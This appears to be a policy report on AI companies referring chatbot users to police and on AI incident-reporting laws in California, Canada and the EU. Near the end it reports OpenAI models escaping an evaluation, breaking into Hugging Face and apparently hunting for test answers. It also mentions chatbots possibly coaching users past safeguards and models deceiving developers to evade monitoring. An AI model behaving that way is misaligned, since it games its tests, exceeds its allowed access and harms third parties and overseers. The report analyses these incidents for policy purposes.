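OpenAI said that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The chats ran over two months. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer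 says he is not guilty.

If the 54 days were consecutive, the police arrested him around 20 June. In that case, OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began, so his case is not one of the 200. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Either referral may have protected someone, but two cases are very little evidence of how the other referrals turned out.

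OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says the report will explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and other threats to community safety, and how well its safeguards work. The report will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings". The examples could show where OpenAI sets its threshold much more clearly than the single published sentence does.

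However, OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular figures. Rijo found no promise to report referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The company promised "meaningful findings", which leaves it free to decide what is meaningful. It already publishes counts of government requests, including 146 for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, so adding a regular count of its own referrals should not be difficult.

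### Anthropic's referrals in San Francisco and Florida

Two of Anthropic's referrals became public in the autumn of 2026. In the first, on a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday that the man intended to kill its employees, and it banned his account. Brinsa's account of the case relies on a police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site.

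The man told the news site that he had been joking. The police had not arrested him by 4 September, and he faced no charges. An Anthropic spokesperson called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended".

If the process worked as intended, it took more than three days to report a man who said he had a rifle and a target. An outsider cannot tell from the dates whether Anthropic was slow to notice the messages or its staff spent the weekend arguing about whether he meant them. The company was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, so the case is weak evidence of how it treats threats to strangers.

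In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, according to her arrest report. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun and mentioned a "last chance". Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages and, because they were so severe, passed them to human reviewers. The company then told law enforcement.

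*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a local television report that a human reviewer had judged the threat credible. Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and the authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. The sheriff said the woman told investigators she used Claude as a diary. As of early October, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled the case.

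Both referrals look defensible based on the messages alone. Each user named a target and claimed to have a gun, and Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed quiet. Neither outcome settles whether the user was dangerous, since someone joking or writing in a diary could have written the same messages as an attacker. These were also fairly easy cases for any threshold. Anthropic's judgement would matter more where the user named no target, as in many of the conversations its reviewers presumably read and close.

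### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced a bill that comes close to this position, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) said in a news release that chatbot companies would have to "be transparent in terms of their reporting thresholds in crisis situations". As introduced, the bill contains no general duty to report a dangerous user to the police.

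Under section 58, a chatbot company would file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. Given the words "if any", a company could apparently comply by stating that it has no such criteria. A company that had notified the police would also have to report how many times, name each agency and describe the circumstances.

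The company would publish a version of the plan that leaves out the circumstances of each notification and any other details of the notification that could prejudice an investigation. The company could also leave out confidential technical or commercial information. Companies might try to use this exception to keep their detailed criteria private, but the Commission would still see them.

Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what it should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not require the danger to be imminent, so the guidelines could recommend reporting earlier than OpenAI's published test does. But they would only be guidelines, and the bill leaves the Commission to write them. Freezenet's *An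 Analysis of Bill C-34* criticises the government for postponing so many decisions, including when an AI company should go to the police.

If someone tells a chatbot that they intend to kill or seriously hurt themselves or another person, section 51 of the bill would require the service to interrupt the conversation immediately and then direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. If the user ignored the suggestion, the bill would not require the service to tell anyone.

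DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) also interprets the transparency rules as requiring companies to publish policies and statistics, not to report incidents. But section 52 would make companies carry out "any measures" that later regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or injure. A future government could perhaps use this section to require a call to the police without passing another act.

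The bill would cover only some services. A chatbot would have to be publicly accessible in Canada and able to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, and it would normally need a minimum number of users, which the government has not yet set. ChatGPT would very probably qualify, but a specialised coding agent might not. Even if it did, the provisions on notifying the police deal with death and serious injury, not stolen data.

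Bill C-34 is not yet law. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of testimony remained by 5 December, and the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the argument has been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

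The Senate must also pass the bill. The government would then have to appoint the Commission's members, and the Commission would have to publish draft regulations for comment, as Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains. DLA Piper expects that some provisions could take years to come into force. Until then, Canadians depend on what companies choose to publish.

### Whether outsiders could check the company's decisions

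The main objection is that the company judges its own conduct. It decides whether a conversation with its own product was dangerous enough to report, and if it decides not to report, usually nobody else learns that there was a decision to make. The public can examine the Florida arrest because Anthropic chose to report. The public learned of OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar only after eight people were dead, and of the alleged flags on Jonathan Gavalas's Gemini account through his father's lawsuit.

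Supporters of discretion can reply that published figures and audits would expose these decisions but still leave them to the company. The most useful figures would show how many cases went to human reviewers, how many the reviewers passed on for investigation, and how many of those the company declined to refer. A sudden fall in the share of cases referred would suggest that the company had quietly raised its threshold.

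Figures alone would not have exposed the mistake in the Tumbler Ridge case. If OpenAI had published them for 2025, Van Rootselaar's case would only have added one to the total that the company declined to refer. An inspector who read a sample of those files that autumn might have found one in which staff had disagreed about calling the police, and could have asked the company's leaders to justify their decision while there was still time to change it. This is a good argument for inspecting declined cases regularly instead of waiting for an attack.

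Inspectors could also check whether the company sends the police a fair record. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's queries and left out ChatGPT's replies. If he is right, the omission could hurt the defence and would hide whatever the model contributed.

Bill C-34 would provide some of this oversight. The Commission could summon witnesses, demand documents and send inspectors into offices with a warrant. It could also fine a company up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. But these powers would be for enforcing the duties in the bill, which do not include deciding correctly whether to call the police. The Commission could apparently penalise a company for misdescribing its criteria, but it would be much harder to punish one that described them honestly and applied them badly.

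Some critics fear that even this much oversight would lead to too many referrals. In an Epoch Times article on the bill's rules for chatbots, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, says he expects companies facing vague obligations and large fines to pass false positives to the police out of caution. The bill does not fine a company for failing to make a referral, so he probably overstates the direct legal pressure. Companies would still have their reputations to protect, because one that had referred very few users would look negligent after the next attack. Publishing only the number of referrals would add to that pressure. If a company also had to publish how many of its referrals the police found to be baseless, it would have a reason to avoid making too many as well as too few, though it would need the police to tell it what they found.

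The bill does not specifically require companies to count the cases they decline to refer. Parliament could add this requirement when the committee considers amendments. The government could also add it later, because section 58 allows regulations to require further information in the safety plans.

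## The privacy case for keeping police reports rare

Luke Neilson's worry about baseless referrals is part of a wider civil-liberties argument that companies should report users to the police only rarely and that no law should push them to do it more often. His organisation, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), makes this argument in Canada, as do two law professors there, Michael Geist and Robert Diab. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, takes a similar position on police demands for chat logs.

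### What people confide, and whether they would stop

EFF lists prompts such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship", which many users would not raise with anyone they know. Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* quotes a lawyer who says that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would keep from a therapist, a parent or a friend. Geist compares chatbots with email in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, saying people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them.

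In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab argues that if users think anything they type could lead to a police report, they will change what they say or stop talking. He is concerned about people who use a chatbot to work through difficult emotions in private. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may benefit most from talking and also be the most likely to trigger a classifier. But this argument assumes that the conversation does some good, which is hard to believe of Van Rootselaar's reported exchanges about weapons.

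Neither Diab nor EFF measures this chilling effect, in which people censor themselves because someone may be watching. The indirect evidence is thin. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers read some flagged chats and could refer imminent threats to the police, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* noted. Futurism collected angry reactions, including one from a blogger reminded of the government surveillance Edward Snowden revealed. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million users the following spring.

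That total can't show whether people stopped raising certain subjects, and many of them may never have heard about the reviewers. According to Wilkins, the woman arrested in Bonita Springs, Florida, apparently didn't know that Anthropic's employees could read what she told Claude. Pfefferkorn cites a different sign that users care about privacy, a surge in downloads of Claude after Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department over issues including mass surveillance of Americans. But the dispute got a lot of publicity, and some of those people may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. The companies could test for a chilling effect themselves, for example by checking whether users bring up violent or suicidal thoughts less often after a well-known arrest.

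Users could also take the same conversation elsewhere. De Mello Barreto notes that companies might shift to models that run on the user's own device, or to homomorphic encryption, which lets a company's computers process text they cannot read. He compares this with WhatsApp, where encryption keeps Meta from seeing the kind of abuse images it finds and reports on public Facebook feeds. A person planning an attack has more reason to switch than someone who is venting, so heavy reporting could leave companies monitoring a less dangerous group of users. But Van Rootselaar just opened a second ChatGPT account after her ban, and other attackers may be no more careful.

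### What a report can do to the user

One reason OpenAI gave for not reporting Van Rootselaar was that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if officers turned up at their door unannounced. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, call this concern "not entirely unreasonable", but they don't think a company should be the one to weigh it. The risk is presumably greatest for someone in a mental health crisis, and a reviewer can't tell from a chat what state that person will be in when the police arrive.

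Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (3 December 2026) describes a recent case in which Anthropic gave the FBI a man's messages and user data after he threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Police in South Korea then visited him and found no dangerous materials. That doesn't prove he was harmless, but a conversation with a chatbot had brought police to his door.

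The Florida arrest raises a different problem. If what people tell a chatbot can count as a criminal threat, a referral can lead to a felony charge even when no attack was coming. As far as anyone has reported, the woman made her threat only to Claude, and the sheriff's office learned of it from Anthropic. She had also mentioned getting a new gun, so it is easy to see why the deputies acted. But if she had written the same words in a paper diary, they would have reached nobody.

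People who deal with violence in their work could be reported to the police too. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks a low threshold for reporting could catch a novelist exploring a murder plot, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), which republished an Al Jazeera article. After OpenAI's disclosure, Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, wondered about the AI tools that lawyers use to sift evidence. In a murder case, that evidence would be full of violent material.

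OpenAI has not published the outcomes of its referrals to police, so nobody outside the company can say how often a referral leads police to someone who was joking or writing fiction.

### How the list of offences could grow

Civil libertarians also fear that a channel built for reporting would-be killers will end up being used to report lesser offences. Pfefferkorn bases this warning on geofence warrants, which police use to make a company identify every phone that was near a crime scene. After Google began complying with them, they grew to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

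Police have tried something similar with chatbots. In 2025 federal investigators were looking for a child exploitation suspect whom they knew only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service, the investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had typed this. They wanted one person, but Pfefferkorn infers that a company able to find him could also list everyone who had entered a given prompt, such as a question about abortion pills.

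The Congressional Research Service also mentions arson, fraud and vandalism cases in which investigators have sought or used chat histories. In one case, the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

In these cases the police demanded the chats or took them from a suspect's phone, so the cases are imperfect evidence about referrals, which a company starts and can stop. But OpenAI's referrals have also widened. They were mainly for child sexual abuse material when Tim Marple worked there, and now include plans for violence. Few people object to that extension, and the next one may be just as easy to defend.

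Within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and soon after the news about Van Rootselaar's account, people suggested that the Canadian government could revive the Online Harms Act and extend it to chatbots. The bill, which died in Parliament in 2025, expressly exempted private communications and proactive monitoring. Geist (2026) points out that the government had added such safeguards after critics attacked an earlier proposal for encouraging platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police. In Geist's view, reviving the bill and extending it to chatbots would mean dismantling those safeguards. According to the Justice Centre, another bill, C-22, would let police obtain information about an internet subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect", where they now need "reasonable grounds to believe".

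### The private search doctrine

In the United States, the constitutional objection depends on who does the searching, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only searches by the government. Under the private search doctrine, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually raises no Fourth Amendment problem when it searches its users' chats on its own initiative and gives the police what it finds, however intimate the chats are. That changes if officials encourage the search or take part in it so much that a court treats it as the government's own.

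Congress stayed within this limit when it legislated on child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires companies to report the material they detect but explicitly imposes no duty to monitor. Federal appeals courts have rejected Fourth Amendment challenges to the section for this reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remained free not to search their users' data.

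The same reasoning could probably support a duty to report threats that a company happens to find, but it might not support a duty to look for them, because the Ninth Circuit relied on the company's choice whether to search. Under a duty to look, a company's software would search hundreds of millions of people's chats on the government's orders, without a warrant.

A law might run into this problem even if it never mentioned searching. If a company had to pay damages for every threat it should have noticed, it would find it hard to stop looking, and a defendant could argue that the law had compelled the search. So the broad version of the *Tarasoff* duty, which covers dangers a therapist "should" have identified, may be harder to defend in court than a duty limited to what reviewers actually found.

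Like Lior, de Mello Barreto warns that a company with a duty to report may decide to monitor less. Supporters of reporting would regard this as a failure of the law, but some privacy advocates would welcome it.

### Whether users can expect their chats to stay private

If a court treated the scanning as government action, it would next ask whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chats. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

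Some judges still apply similar reasoning to digital records. In February 2026 a federal court ruled that a defendant named Heppner could not stop prosecutors from using documents about his defence that he had produced with Claude. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), one reason was that users "do not have substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a public AI platform. That ruling was about lawyer-client confidentiality and did not decide what the police may search. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court came closer to that question in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, which held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, as the lawyer William Fallon notes.

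Other decisions favour the user. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails that a provider stores for them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the third-party doctrine alone did not allow police to obtain 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. De Mello Barreto takes three tests from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid handing them over. Chats are very revealing and cover more of people's lives every year. The case for protecting them is weakest on the third test, because users decide what to type.

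That weakness now looks less serious. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a robbery suspect's location data from Google, even though he had opted in to the tracking. The Court left open whether the warrant was valid, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, likened the data to "an electronic diary", which is almost how the Florida woman described her chats with Claude.

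*Chatrie* was about location data, but the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary also lists emails and documents on Google's servers among the things a user reasonably regards as his own. A prompt seems closer to an email than to location data, so Best Lawyers recommends *Warshak* as the better authority for chat logs. The ACLU of Massachusetts thinks the Supreme Court is close to abandoning the third-party doctrine for material in the cloud. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn was more cautious because many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly and could do the same again. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal decision on whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories.

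Even if users won completely on this point, a company could still voluntarily give their chats to the police under the private search doctrine, because *Warshak*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* limit only what the police may take from it. The company's own policies limit voluntary disclosure, as do statutes such as the Stored Communications Act, which has an emergency exception and may not apply to chatbots.

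### What the bank cases would allow

Congress could also order companies to keep records without ordering them to search. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered to the Court that the government still needed legal process to access the records directly, that the rules covered particular kinds of transaction, and that the records had a clear link to law enforcement.

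He thinks a law on AI could copy these features but might need to go further, because a chat can expose thoughts and relationships that a bank record does not. If courts apply *Carpenter* to chats, he expects them to be suspicious of blanket monitoring. In Canada, the Justice Centre says that reporting rules may violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from unreasonable search. Owen and Hayes, who want chatbots regulated, also think that reporting private conversations on a large scale "sits uneasily" with the Charter.

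### Safeguards that could make reporting acceptable

De Mello Barreto suggests six safeguards for a law that would require AI companies to monitor for misuse, though he acknowledges that the safeguards may be more than necessary.

| Safeguard | Objection it would answer | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of grave harms, with software looking only for signs of those | Reports will spread to lesser offences | Legislators can lengthen the list |
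| No bulk transfer of chats that the software did not flag | Police will browse everyone's conversations | Flagged chats may come from innocent users |
| Deletion after a set period, unless a warrant preserves the data | Old conversations will resurface years later | Harm that occurs before the deletion date |
| No police use of the data except to prevent catastrophic harm | A report about one danger will lead to charges over something else | The visit itself |
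| Independent boards that review patterns of monitoring | Companies and police will widen the system quietly | Mistakes in single cases |
| A right to sue over improper access or sharing | People whose data others misuse have no remedy | Reports made properly but in error |

The closed list would probably do the most to keep people talking, because users could know exactly what might get them reported. But de Mello Barreto's examples are building biological weapons and hacking critical infrastructure, and a law confined to those would not have covered Van Rootselaar. If legislators added mass shootings, the law would also cover conversations where it is very hard to tell a fantasy from a plan.

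A stronger limit on later use could bar prosecutors from charging someone merely for words that a company had flagged. Deputies in Florida could then have visited the woman and asked about the gun, but they could not have arrested her for what she told Claude. This would do much to protect people who use a chatbot as a diary. Police would probably resist it, since a charge may be the only way to detain someone they believe is dangerous.

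None of the six safeguards does much to help a person whom officers visit by mistake. Some Canadian commentators have suggested that companies report to an independent commission instead, where trained threat assessors would decide what to pass on to the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that works this way. Diab accepts that such a commission could reduce over-reporting, but objects that it would still have to work from fragments of conversation and that companies would still have to scan everyone's chats to supply them.

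EFF wants the companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, publish regular counts of the demands they receive, and notify users before complying with a demand so that users can contest it. Advance notice would be hard to extend to referrals, because it could warn someone who really was planning an attack.

### The reply from supporters of reporting

AI companies already read users' chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with them. One woman who did this work felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Users lose some privacy when such a team reads their chats, and keeping police reports rare does not restore it.

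On this view, the remaining question is whether companies should follow their own rules or public ones. Owen and Hayes say that the trade-off between privacy and safety "cannot be a company's unilateral call". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a consistent national threshold for reporting people who are plotting violence, according to the radio station 620 CKRM. De Mello Barreto argues that clear law could even improve privacy, because companies that are unsure of their obligations may give the government more than they have to. He recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later regretted giving in to officials' pressure to remove content during the pandemic.

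This is a good answer to anyone who fears that a reporting law would introduce surveillance at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it works less well for companies that do not yet screen their users' chats. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing a company to set up a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", although she did not dismiss the danger that AI could help someone commit a mass killing. The answer also does not persuade people who think OpenAI should read less. Diab accepts that companies will review some chats, but he would rather they develop voluntary standards with the police and mental health experts than face a strict duty.

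Sam Altman has called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist, a lawyer or a doctor. Therapists in most American states are allowed or required to disclose a serious threat, so his position is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of reporting users than Futurism suggested.

Public rules could limit reporting as well as require it. Eby's threshold would be a minimum, so a company would break the law if it didn't report a case above it. Parliament could also forbid referrals below the threshold, which would stop companies from protecting themselves by sending the police every violent chat they found. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act may already restrict such referrals, if it covers chatbots. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over what companies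 have to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

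## The case for reporting to a regulator

A report to a regulator raises fewer privacy problems than a report to the police, because it can usually leave out the user's identity. A regulator wants to know how the model or its safeguards failed, whether the failure could happen again, and whether other companies' models have the same weakness.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a regulator would have wanted to know how the shooter got back onto ChatGPT after her ban, and whether the chatbot did suggest a way around its own safeguards. The regulator could then have tested the same method on other companies' chatbots, all without learning her name.

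Companies know much more than governments about what their models can do, and they may prefer to keep embarrassing failures to themselves. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that a duty to report helps close this gap. They add that real incidents can settle both political and factual disagreements about AI risk.

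Voluntary practice has varied between companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared their commitments. OpenAI described formal plans for responding to incidents, with thresholds for escalating them, but the institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

A regulator that receives a summary two weeks after the event cannot stop a shooting, so these reports would add to police referrals rather than replace them.

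### What the state laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every critical safety incident involving such a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

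| What happens | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes about | Probably more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
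| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the episode must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk |

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must contribute materially to a single disaster of that size in one of three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it can escape the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form, and they exclude falls in a company's share price.

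An earlier version of SB 53 was broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made to satisfy opponents. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

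### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to make an ordinary report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

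California's 24-hour rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require someone to have suffered harm, so the rule mainly covers disasters that are still going on. It doesn't require a developer to warn anyone when it finds a user planning a massacre for next week.

The report is short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not ask for the user's name. The developer can amend the report as it learns more, and members of the public can file reports too.

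The state exempts these reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. A family whose relative died in an incident could therefore learn very little from the report, though they could still sue.

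Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

SB 53 gets information to the state in two other ways. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to think the company has broken the law, and the company may not punish them for it. This protection gives the state some chance of hearing from staff who disagree with their employer's decision not to report. But the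 law did not yet exist when OpenAI employees wanted to call the police about Van Rootselaar, and it would have done little for them anyway, because one person's plan for a shooting falls far below the catastrophic threshold.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must report serious incidents involving such a model without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

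An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to meet the definition. The word "indirectly" also covers cases where a person rather than the model did the harm, though people could still dispute how much the model contributed.

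The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds deadlines to the Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to make a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

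The code also asks for more detail than California does. The first report covers the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then provides an analysis of the root cause, sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of its end. It can usually still explain this without identifying the user.

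### Three attacks under these rules

Each of the following attacks would probably alarm the public, yet none clearly requires a report under the state laws.

| Attack | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A shooting planned with a chatbot | Almost certainly no report | Nothing before the attack; after a death, arguably a report to the AI Office within 10 days |
| Intrusions into about thirty organisations, with no deaths | Probably no report | Probably a report to the AI Office within 5 days under the code, or 2 if the attack seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
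| A biological attack stopped before release | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The Van Rootselaar shooting killed eight people and injured about two dozen, so it was too small to qualify under the state laws. A larger shooting would not qualify either, because advice about guns is not expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, and the gunman, not the model, commits the murders. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer might argue that a chatbot that coaches users to evade its safeguards is out of its developer's control, but the argument would be weak.

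In the EU, the duty to report would depend on whether the chatbot indirectly led to the deaths. The Finnish school stabbing of May 2025 happened before the Act's reporting duty applied. If something similar happened today, OpenAI could argue that the boy would have attacked the girls anyway, and the authorities could answer that four months of help with preparations must have contributed. A cautious company would report within 15 days, or ten if someone died. But the EU duty begins only after someone comes to harm, so it would not have led to a warning in either case.

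The intrusions resemble the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Without a death or injury, neither stolen weights nor loss of control could count under SB 53. The harm from a single incident would have to exceed $1 billion. The law counts intangible property, so valuable trade secrets might reach that total. But it is unclear whether an owner has "lost" a file that someone copied, or whether thirty break-ins are one incident.

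The model would also have to work without meaningful human oversight. If the hackers choose the targets and approve the important steps, they are arguably supervising it, and the statute doesn't require a supervisor to have good intentions. Their involvement could therefore keep the espionage operation out of the reporting law. The rule on deceptive models is unlikely to apply, because it covers models that deceive their developers, not hackers who do.

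The EU code is clearer, at least if some of the victims are in the EU, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the code would have to consider the Act's definition, which does not mention cyberattacks, and could conclude that stealing data did not seriously harm anyone's property.

**The biological attack.** In this example, a user gets expert-level help with making a pathogen, and the police arrest him before he releases it. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed in September 2026, refers to multiple apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. Help of this kind is the first example in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But a critical safety incident requires harm from that risk, and in this case there is none.

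The answer would be less certain if the pathogen made the user himself ill. On one reading, any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough. Arnold and Llerena take the other view, that more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury.

The EU's definition has the same gap because it also depends on harm that has already occurred. The code covers related near misses, but only as part of a report on an incident that did happen. A developer that found the user before his arrest could still call the police voluntarily, and the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception would very probably allow it. But the regulators responsible for catastrophic risk might never hear that a model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

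### The Hugging Face breach

A real incident tested the state laws in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly known, and the other was unreleased. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the models had accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

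Nobody died or was injured, so the breach could qualify only under the rule on deceptive models. Arnold and Llerena note that the models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But the models may simply have used every means they could find, without trying to hide anything. The rule also excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to provoke. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on another company, so the breach arguably still qualified on this point.

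The rule's last requirement, that the breach demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The breach showed that models could carry out a sophisticated attack on their own, but it did limited financial damage, and the prospect of a disaster with more than 50 victims remained remote. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials also said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

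Arnold and Llerena have a good objection to this part of the law. A company has to determine whether a model was deceptive and whether the danger has increased before it knows whether to report. Those are the questions a regulator would want to investigate after receiving a report.

The EU code would probably have required a report, since OpenAI had signed the code and the breach was a cyberattack. This is less certain because the model was unreleased, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. The Commission also could not fine anyone over such a report in July.

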